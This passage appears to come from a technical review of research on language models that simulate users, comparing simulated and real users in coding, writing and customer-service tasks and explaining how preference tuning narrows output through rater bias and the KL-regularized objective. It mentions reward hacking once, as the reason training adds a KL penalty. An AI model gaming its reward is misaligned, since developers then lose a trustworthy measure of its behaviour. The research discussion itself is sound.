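|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
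| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.387 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Every simulator was further from real users in writing than in coding. Several writing scores are close to the maximum of 0.69, so the users those simulators produce rarely fall into the same clusters as real ones.

Larger models did not reliably do better. The Gemma and GPT-OSS families improved steadily with size, but Llama-3.1-8B beat Llama-3.3-70B, and Qwen3.5-9B beat Qwen3.5-35B. HumanLM-opinion, an 8-billion-parameter version of Wu and colleagues' simulator, tied with the best closed models in coding. UserLM-8b scored best in writing, but its training data overlaps with the test conversations, so that result calls for some caution.

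A small experiment also supports Kang and colleagues' case for base models. On the writing task, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.557 and its post-trained version scored 0.609. Mehri and colleagues call the result preliminary because it covers one pair of models on one task.

The next table shows where the gap arises in coding, with a separate comparison for each facet.

| | Other real users | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8b | HumanLM-opinion |
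|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.229 | 0.180 |
| Background information | 0.029 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Responses to the assistant | 0.032 | 0.302 | 0.279 | 0.408 | 0.341 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.417 | 0.550 | 0.356 | 0.527 |
| Dialogue acts (DAMSL) | 0.026 | 0.429 | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Dialogue acts (SGD) | 0.321 | 0.627 | 0.676 | 0.505 | 0.591 |

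Simulators ask for things much as real users do, but their style and dialogue acts differ. UserLM-8b has the most human style of the 24, but it trails GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in how it makes requests and responds to answers, which helps explain its middling result in coding. Mehri and colleagues conclude that trained simulators have a larger advantage on the harder facets. This is true of UserLM-8b's style, but in coding neither trained simulator beats GPT-5.4 on DAMSL dialogue acts.

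The SGD row is less reliable than the others. Two groups of real users differ by 0.321 there, about ten times as much as on any other facet, so something other than simulation must account for part of the score.

Some of the overall gap may come from the difference in assistants. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, while the simulated users were talking to Qwen3.5-122B, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The real-user baseline does not include this change of assistant. The goal summaries also leave out context that the original users had, such as their experience and what they had already tried.

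### Missing behaviour and invented behaviour

Mehri and colleagues also report KL divergence in both directions. One direction measures real behaviour that a simulator misses, and the other measures simulated behaviour that real users don't show. The two values are nearly equal for most simulators (0.261 and 0.265 for GPT-5.4 in coding), which seems to show that simulators make both errors to about the same extent.

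The near-equality is weak evidence, though, because it may come from smoothing. The researchers added a constant to every cluster to avoid infinite values, and the constant must have been large. Without smoothing, the two KL values would average at least twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but for GPT-5.4 they average 0.263 and the divergence is 0.248. These figures fit a procedure that averages each distribution with a uniform distribution over all clusters. For the always-plain travel simulator and its three kinds of reply, this procedure changes the KL values from infinity and 1 bit to 0.19 and 0.18 bits, making them almost equal even though the simulator never makes a kind of reply that real users don't.

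The clusters give better evidence. Mehri and colleagues divided the clusters for Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding into those with mostly real users, those with mostly simulated users and those with a balance of both, then identified the terms that distinguished each group's descriptions. Balanced clusters feature ordinary problem-solving, such as asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and pointing out errors. Clusters of mostly real users feature terse messages, bare commands and a purely transactional manner. In clusters of mostly simulated users, the typical user is enthusiastic, friendly and grateful.

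Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore produces too few curt users and too many cheerful ones. Many of its simulated users belong to kinds that are rare among real users, whereas a lack of diversity alone would concentrate them in a few common kinds. Making this simulator more varied would not be enough. Some of the excess may be an artefact, because several of the distinctive terms refer to ending the conversation, and simulators had to send a signal to do so while real users just stopped.

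UserLM-8b shows the clearest imbalance between the two KL values, with 0.328 for missing behaviour and 0.388 for invented behaviour in coding. This fits Naous and colleagues' finding that UserLM-8b adds its own demands to a task.

Mehri and colleagues did not ask judges how realistic the conversations seemed, so their results cannot show a trade-off between realism and diversity. Judges would have to rate the same conversations to show whether the simulators that seem most human also cover the widest range of real behaviour.

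### Simulated and real customers

In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark for AI agents, a simulated customer contacts an airline or shop to change a booking or return a purchase, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

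| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it unfortunately did not remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to finish the task, compared with the simulator's three. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

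Customers like the ones GPT-4o plays make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most simulators, reaching 77.8%, but lower with the four that developers had trained to imitate users or to sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the trained models' difficulty in following complex role-play instructions. The same difficulty could explain part of the drop in GPT-4o's score when Naous and colleagues made UserLM-8b the user.

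The friendliness also affects ratings. When GPT-5.1 assessed conversations that participants had already rated, it overestimated how human-like the agent was by 55% of the rating scale.

Zhou and colleagues combine their results into an index from 0 to 100. It averages four scores for behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates match and one for how closely the ratings match. For a behaviour that occurs at rate M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

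200 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's short messages score 200 × 1 / 30, or about 7. On the whole index, groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8b scored 62.0. HumanLM-opinion came last with 46.9, although it nearly tied for first in Mehri and colleagues' coding comparison, so a simulator that behaves realistically on one task can evidently do poorly on another.

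Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as "stylistically uniform", but most of their measures are average rates, which give little information about differences between customers. Half of GPT-4o's messages could be polite because every customer is polite half the time, or because half the customers are always polite. The human participants were also acting out assigned roles, so they may have been less frustrated than customers with a real problem.

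*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that simulated individuals resemble one another. The researchers used three months of activity by 200 people on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and asked models to predict each person's next action from a profile and the person's history. The real users behaved in clearly distinct ways, while the simulated users overlapped heavily. The models also predicted too much activity and too few negative reactions. The researchers call the result a "positive average person".

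### Combining simulators

Choosing one of several simulators at random for each conversation can widen the range of behaviour. Suppose one travel simulator always answers plainly, while another answers vaguely 60% of the time and complains 40% of the time. Each imitates real users poorly, but an even mixture of the two matches the human proportions exactly, with 50% plain answers, 30% vague answers and 20% complaints. Mixing two simulators that both always answer plainly would not widen the range.

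Most simulators are too similar for this to help much. When Mehri and colleagues compared the 24 simulators with one another, 30% of the comparisons gave a divergence below 0.10, far less than the distance from any simulator to real users. UserLM-8b differed most from the others, with an average divergence of 0.41.

The best mixture in coding was Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4, which had a divergence of 0.226, compared with 0.246 for Gemini alone. In writing, UserLM-8b had a divergence of 0.401 when paired with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, compared with 0.411 alone. Pairing it with Gemma 4 31B or GPT-OSS-120B was worse than using it alone. In coding, adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B raised the divergence from 0.297 to 0.346.

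Even the best coding mixture closed only about 9% of the gap between Gemini and the real-user baseline. A mixture can only produce behaviour that at least one of its simulators already produces, so combining two cheerful simulators cannot add curt users. Mixing can make an unrealistic habit less frequent if only one simulator has it, but not if both do.

### Why persona prompts do not restore variety

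Another common remedy is to give the simulator a persona, such as an occupation and some interests, or instructions about how to behave. Zhou and colleagues used the differences they had found to write a prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. The table compares this prompt with the standard one on 50 of the τ-bench tasks.

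| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt brought the simulated customers' politeness and early sharing of information closer to the human level. But it doubled their rate of uncertainty, which had been about right, and failed to produce the requested frustration. Overall, the customers became less realistic. Such an instruction gives every customer the same list of traits, without specifying which customers, or how many, should be uncertain.

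More specific personas can make simulators even wordier. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when playing simply "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona made to fit the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic asking about diabetes. Task-specific personas also increased the word counts of GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3, but by much less.

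### Sampling behaviour from real users

*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, October 2026) proposes a three-stage method that takes the choice of behaviour away from the simulator.

In the mining stage, GPT-5-mini compares small groups of real conversations and lists ways users behave alike or differently, with a supporting quotation for each. The researchers used 600 coding conversations from WildChat, separate from those in the test. They made a compact list of 84 attributes and a detailed list of 465, then had the model record which attributes appear in each conversation. The compact list includes, for example, skipping any greeting, which 90% of users do, and phrasing requests as commands, which 61% do.

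In the sampling stage, a program builds a profile for each simulated user from these records. It goes through the attributes in random order and makes each choice depend on the earlier ones, so that combinations common among real users stay common. If too few real conversations match all the earlier choices, the program drops the least informative ones until at least ten conversations match. The probability of option v is then

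(n + 0.2) / (N + 0.2K),

where N is the number of matching conversations, n is how many of them have option v, and K is the number of options. If 12 conversations match and the user gives commands in 9 of them, the probability of commands is 9.2 / 12.4, or 0.74, when there are two options. The small constant lets the program create combinations that never occurred among the 600 users.

In the rendering stage, the simulator receives the user's goal, the sampled profile, and short quotations from real users as examples of most behaviours. It then holds the conversation.

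Triaridis and colleagues compared these profiles with a goal alone and with personas suited to coding from PersonaHub, a large public collection. They followed Mehri and colleagues' procedure on the same 5,000 real coding conversations, but used different models to describe the users and play the assistant. The scores in the table are again Jensen–Shannon divergences from real users, but they are not comparable with the earlier ones because the models differ.

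| | Goal only | With persona | Compact profile | Detailed profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.532 | 0.537 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.309 | 0.316 |
| GPT-4o | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.366 | 0.373 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.607 | 0.617 | 0.328 | 0.313 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.298 | 0.315 |

Personas made the divergence slightly worse and reduced coverage for four of the five models. Coverage is the share of real users' clusters that contain at least one simulated user, and GPT-4o's fell from 30% to 26%. A persona can change what a user knows or cares about, but a simulated accountant and a simulated game designer may both greet the assistant warmly and explain their requests in full sentences.

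The sampled profiles reduced the divergence by 40% to 51% for four models and raised GPT-4o's coverage to 73%. GPT-5-mini improved by only 9%. The large gains show that these models can produce much more of the human range when a prompt specifies it, though they rarely do so by default.

A simpler test with weather reports gave a similar result. Triaridis and colleagues first had GPT-5-mini write 300 reports based on real weather in ten cities. When they then asked it for new reports and gave it only the city's name, its reports covered 21% of the combinations of temperature, sky, wind and precipitation that occurred there the following year. Putting all 300 earlier reports in the prompt as varied examples raised this to only 24%. Drawing the conditions at random outside the model first raised it to 68%.

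It is less clear how much of the gain in user simulation comes from variety, though the higher coverage suggests that variety contributed. Because 90% of real users skip the greeting, most profiles include an instruction to skip it, which would correct an unrealistic habit even if every profile were identical. The real quotations, which the persona condition lacked, may also have improved the style. Giving every simulated user the same typical profile, with quotations, would separate these effects from the benefit of sampling.

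The mined attributes also resemble the facets in the test, since both concern how users make requests, give background and respond to answers. A simulator that follows a profile is therefore likely to show the kinds of behaviour the test records. Triaridis and colleagues did not ask judges whether the simulated users seemed human, and a simulator that acts out a long list of habits might match the real clusters and still sound artificial.

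## How preference tuning narrows output: rater taste and the training objective

Kang and colleagues found that post-trained models write less varied messages than the base models they come from. In October 2025, two research groups proposed explanations that start from the same formula. One argued that the people who rate answers prefer familiar text and that training amplifies this preference. The other argued that the training objective often has a narrow solution regardless of what raters prefer, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model.

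### The shared formula

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy. For a given prompt, it is a distribution over possible replies. To limit reward hacking, the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here y is a possible reply, π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to it, and r(y) is its reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and reduces the influence of reward.

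The policy with the highest possible value of J is

π*(y) = (1/Z) · π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all replies and makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each reply reweighted according to its reward. The proof is short. The objective can be rearranged into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The policy affects only the second term, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*.

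The formula also applies to DPO, which was derived from this solution. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the formula doesn't always apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because some developers leave out the KL penalty.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of diversity to typicality bias in the raters. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To measure how familiar a text is, they use its log-probability under a base model, which has learned what text is common. They then split the reward into two parts:

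r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y).

The first part is the reply's real quality. The second is the bonus for familiarity, and α is its size. (A noise term that depends only on the prompt cancels out.) Since exp[(α/β) · log π_ref(y)] is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Without any bias the exponent is 1. With any positive bias it is larger, which makes likely replies likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

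Suppose developers tune a travel simulator whose reference model matches real users exactly, giving plain answers with probability 0.5, vague ones with 0.3 and complaints with 0.2. The raters think all three are equally good, but α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which normalize to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Tuning therefore raises the ratio of plain answers to complaints from 2.5 to about 16.

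When replies are equally good, an exponent of three has the same effect as sampling whole replies from the reference model at a temperature of one third. As the exponent grows, nearly all the probability goes to the reference model's most likely reply. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe typicality bias as a tiebreaker, which matters most when many replies are equally good, as with jokes, stories and simulated people.

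The derivation assumes that the same model measures familiarity and appears in the KL penalty. In practice, developers usually start preference tuning from a supervised fine-tuned model. The best policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to the fine-tuned model's probability times the base model's probability to the power α/β. The bias still favours familiar replies, but it no longer simply sharpens one distribution.

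### How strong the preference is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

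The estimate of α was positive with both base models, at 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, a response's predicted chance of winning rises by 17 to 19 percentage points when it goes from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical. Estimates from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for differences in correctness, were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

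Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The base models gave the preferred response the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence of bias, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores, so the preferred responses may have been better. UltraFeedback, one of the four, contains GPT-4's preferences instead of people's.

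Even the HelpSteer result doesn't fully separate taste from quality. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or more relevant, and clear writing may also be more predictable. So some of the estimated α could reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

It is also hard to work out from these estimates how much diversity a model would lose, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. If every reply is T tokens long, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βT). With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 1.57 for replies of ten tokens but only 1.06 for replies of a hundred. The exponent of 3 in the travel example would need a stronger bias or a weaker penalty. If the same α applied to users' messages, which are often short, they would lose more variety than long answers.

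More data of the same kind would not remove the reward model's bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would reproduce their taste for such answers.

### An objective with a narrow solution

The second explanation doesn't depend on what raters like. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what the model would look like if training reached the exact optimum. Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z and gives the odds between them:

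π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β].

A gap in reward therefore has an exponential effect on the odds. With a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by e³, or about 20. If the reward model scores plain travel answers at 1.0 and vague answers or ones with a complaint at 0.7, the best policy gives a plain answer about 95% of the time, a vague one 3% and one with a complaint 2%. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³, so the model would in effect give only the highest-scoring reply. The gap could reflect a real difference in quality, a rater's taste or an error in the reward model.

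If two replies have equal rewards, the exponential term is 1 and their relative odds are the same as in the reference model. This often happens with verifiable rewards, where a program gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, for any positive β. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a failure because they want every good answer to have a high probability. But it can be useful for a user simulator, because equal rewards preserve the proportions among real users if the reference model already matches them.

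When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one the best policy favours. In one of the paper's examples, the reference model makes the first answer about 6.7 times as likely as the second, but the first has a reward of 0.75 and the second has 1.0. The best policy favours the first answer when β is above about 0.13 and the second when it is lower. The two are equally likely only at that value, so raising or lowering β does not reliably increase diversity.

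*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every reply the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, but a behaviour that rare would never appear in a test with a few hundred simulated users.

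Another possible remedy is to reverse the direction of the KL penalty, so that it penalizes the policy for losing behaviors that the reference model has. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, 2026) reports that penalties of this general kind improved results on mathematics and database queries, both for a single attempt and for the chance of at least one success in several attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed penalty leads to a different formula, whose solution can also be narrow. In their analysis, the direction matters less than the size of β, the gaps in reward and the reference model's probabilities.

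### Changing the reward: MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that the best policy gives every good reply the same probability. The developer chooses a threshold τ for a good reply. Among the replies that reach it, the program picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor, z. Every good reply y then receives the reward

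r̄(y) = r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Replies below the threshold keep their original reward. The extra term gives good but unlikely replies a bonus that exactly cancels their disadvantage in the reference model. In the travel example, with a β of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for all three kinds of reply, the plain answer is the anchor. The vague answer's reward rises to 1.05 and the complaint's to 1.09. These small changes make each kind of reply one third of the total.

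GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a simple task, in which Qwen2.5-3B had to produce either 1 or 2 at random and received full reward for either. In all but one run with the standard objective, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured before training. In many of the MARA runs, the model produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

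The second test was open-ended chat. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat prompts with a reward model and compared MARA with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. Higher is better in every column.

| | Score from a second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
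| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved both quality and variety of wording over the two standard methods. Its gain in distinct kinds of answer is less certain, because each of those figures has a standard error of about 0.25. Variety in meaning fell below the starting model's level under every method, including MARA. A third test, on designing drug-like molecules, had a similar pattern. Within a fixed budget, MARA found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569 in one task), but they were no more varied in overall structure.

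A user simulator trained with MARA would complain as often as it answers plainly, whereas real users complain much less often. One third of each kind of reply is still closer to the human proportions than the result of typicality bias, with a KL(P‖Q) of 0.10 bits against 0.33. If the simulator's reference model already resembles real users, giving every acceptable reply the same reward would be simpler and would suit the simulator better, because the formula then returns the reference model's own proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test this.

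*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward itself. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the best-scoring reply is optimal. In this account, the penalty only weakens that tendency. The proposed fix divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare outcomes receive more reward. Outcomes then occur in proportion to their original rewards. A reply with a reward of 1.0 would be about 1.4 times as common as one with 0.7. If the two were equally likely before tuning, the standard objective with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1 would make the first 20 times as common.

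### Verbalized sampling

Developers can change rewards only while training a model. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke.

One argument is that a narrowed model still gives its most typical response to every prompt, but when the prompt asks for a distribution, the most typical response is itself varied. A supporting proof shows that such a response could reproduce the base model's distribution. The proof assumes that the model writes the right probabilities, so it doesn't show that this happens in practice.

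The table compares the standard version of the method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a list without probabilities. All figures except the human ratings are averages over several models. Higher figures are better except in the die-roll row.

| | One answer | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: variety rated by people, 1 to 4 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories: variety rated by people, 1 to 4 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
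| Jokes: variety rated by people, 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Open questions: share of valid answers found | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Die rolls: KL divergence from a fair die | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Invented maths problems: accuracy of models trained on them | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |
| Factual questions: accuracy of the top answer | 0.310 | 0.313 | 0.329 |

Verbalized sampling produces much more varied output than asking for one answer at a time. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model for a joke about cars five times, it told the same joke about a flat tyre and a fork in the road every time, but with verbalized sampling it told five different ones. For questions such as "Name a US state", 100 answers requested one at a time covered only a tenth of the valid ones. Diversity also had practical value when models were trained on the invented maths problems. Models trained on the more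 varied problems improved, while those trained on problems requested one at a time scored below the 32.8% they had achieved without the extra training.

For jokes, open questions and die rolls, though, most of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once, and asking for their probabilities adds little. The probabilities matter more for poems and stories, where a list without them barely helped.

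The method's effect on quality depends on the model. As scored by a judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems improved from 60.6 to 69.7, but GPT-4.1's fell from 68.6 to 63.7. GPT-4.1's poems scored 69.6 in a multi-turn version, in which the user asks for further batches. More capable models gained more diversity from the method than smaller ones did.

### Simulating a person asked to donate

The test closest to user simulation used PersuasionForGood, a set of conversations in which one participant tries to persuade another to give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children. Zhang and colleagues had models play the person being persuaded in 200 of these conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the persuader. Each model received a description of the real participant. With verbalized sampling, the model proposed several messages at each turn, and a program picked one.

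They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare real and simulated donations. For example, if 60% of real participants gave nothing but only 30% of simulated ones did, the statistic would be at least 0.3. The table gives averages over nine models. It also includes a small Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on other conversations from the same collection.

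| | Gap in donation distribution | Error per conversation | Distinct words | Distinct three-word sequences | Variety of meaning | Reading level (school grade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | – | – | 0.419 | 0.892 | 0.721 | 3.6 |
| One message at a time | 0.390 | 0.649 | 0.178 | 0.874 | 0.577 | 5.1 |
| List | 0.287 | 0.638 | 0.234 | 0.913 | 0.641 | 5.4 |
| Verbalized sampling, random pick | 0.198 | 0.625 | 0.269 | 0.924 | 0.664 | 5.2 |
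| Verbalized sampling, pick by probability | 0.246 | 0.628 | 0.264 | 0.924 | 0.659 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.119 | 0.608 | 0.400 | 0.888 | 0.696 | 3.5 |

Verbalized sampling roughly halved the gap between the simulated and real distributions of donations, but the models hardly improved at predicting what a particular person would give. Picking a message at random worked better than following the stated probabilities, so those probabilities were not the source of the gain.

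The language became more varied and, on most measures, closer to that of real participants. But the share of distinct three-word sequences rose above the human level, and the reading level stayed well above it. The small fine-tuned model was closer to people on every measure of language, and only one of the nine prompted models, DeepSeek-R1, had a smaller gap in donations (0.114). Zhang and colleagues also report more human-like behaviour, such as a simulated participant who offers ten cents and then withdraws the offer because money for groceries is tight. They support this with selected examples and did not ask judges whether the simulated participants seemed human.

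### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Verbalized sampling would not work if tuning had erased a model's knowledge of the alternatives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts.

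Their measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The always-plain travel simulator would be 0.5 away from real users. Over five simple tasks, GPT-4o's average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52 with eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time. The distance fell to 0.03 with two prompts that asked it to describe the distribution, as a list of examples or as probabilities.

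The second result is less impressive than it looks because the prompt stated the target, which the model could simply repeat. Survey questions are a harder test. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 people with different demographic profiles. The average distance between these answers and the real distribution was 0.46. When they asked the model once per question to estimate how the public had answered, the distance fell to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where its estimates were least accurate, they were closer to the real distribution (0.34) than the role-played answers were (0.49).

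Part of the trouble is that each simulated person's answers hardly vary. In a smaller test, Jang and colleagues asked the same persona the same question 50 times, and 57% of the persona-question pairs produced an identical answer every time. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not help. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question from one persona to the next reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. It also made the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans more like the real ones, so the added variety was not just noise.

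Raising the temperature to OpenAI's limit of 2 could not have fixed the worst cases. On the 70/30 task, the model gave its top answer so much probability that recovering the right proportions would take a temperature of about 17.

A simulated user has to send actual messages, which a description of the public does not provide. A program could draw a behaviour from the probabilities a model describes, then have the model write a matching message. Triaridis and colleagues used a similar method but took the proportions from real conversations, which is safer where such data exist.

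### What the evidence supports

Typicality bias and the narrow objective are compatible explanations, because Zhang and colleagues make a claim about what the reward contains, while GX-Chen and colleagues describe what the objective does with any reward. In the travel example, the bonus for familiarity gives plain answers a reward 0.18 higher than complaints. Because the penalty is weak (β = 0.1), even this small difference multiplies the odds of a plain answer over a complaint by 6.25, from 2.5:1 to about 16:1.

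The two explanations make different predictions. If rater taste is the main cause, training on ratings from people who don't favor familiar text should produce a more varied model at the same β. If the objective is the main cause, narrowing should also occur without raters, and changing β or the scale of the reward should change how much the output narrows.

The evidence for the second prediction is more direct. When a model was trained to produce 1 or 2, a program gave the rewards, so raters' taste could not have played a part, yet the model still ended up giving only one answer. Changing the reward, as MARA did, often prevented this. Zhang and colleagues show that raters favour familiar text, but they did not compare the diversity of models trained with and without that bias. Verbalized sampling would be expected to work under any explanation in which the model can still produce the alternatives,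 so its success does not show which explanation is right.

GX-Chen and colleagues' formula does not fully explain their result. Because 1 and 2 had the same reward, the formula predicts that the starting ratio between them should stay the same, yet nearly every run stopped producing one of the numbers entirely. The starting ratio may have been very lopsided. Alternatively, one number may have gained a small lead by chance during training, and little stops such a lead from growing when two answers earn the same reward and the penalty is weak.

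Neither explanation accounts for every loss of diversity. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks with a stated target. After instruction tuning, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. The Mistral model's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a model can apparently become worse at sampling without raters' preferences or a reward. Extra training in general isn't the cause either, since a version of Qwen with much more pretraining on code had a distance of only 0.17. Jang and colleagues found losses at each later stage of training in another model family, but acknowledge that their comparisons don't isolate what each stage contributes.

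Preference tuning can also make a model collapse into repeating a tiny vocabulary, for reasons that have little to do with rater taste or the objective's ideal solution. *ECHO* (2026) attributes this collapse to training that shifts the model's internal states in nearly the same direction for every prompt. The shift is almost the same for preferred and rejected responses, so the damage barely affects the training objective, which compares the two. Partly cancelling the shift's effect during generation reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to zero on 60 test prompts. The collapsed text is obviously bad, whereas a model narrowed by typicality bias can still write replies that all look good.

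### From familiar text to judged realism

Typicality bias could produce the trade-off between realism and diversity if the people or models who judge realism share the raters' taste for familiar text. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues measured whether raters find familiar text more helpful, and none of these studies tested whether judges find it more human.

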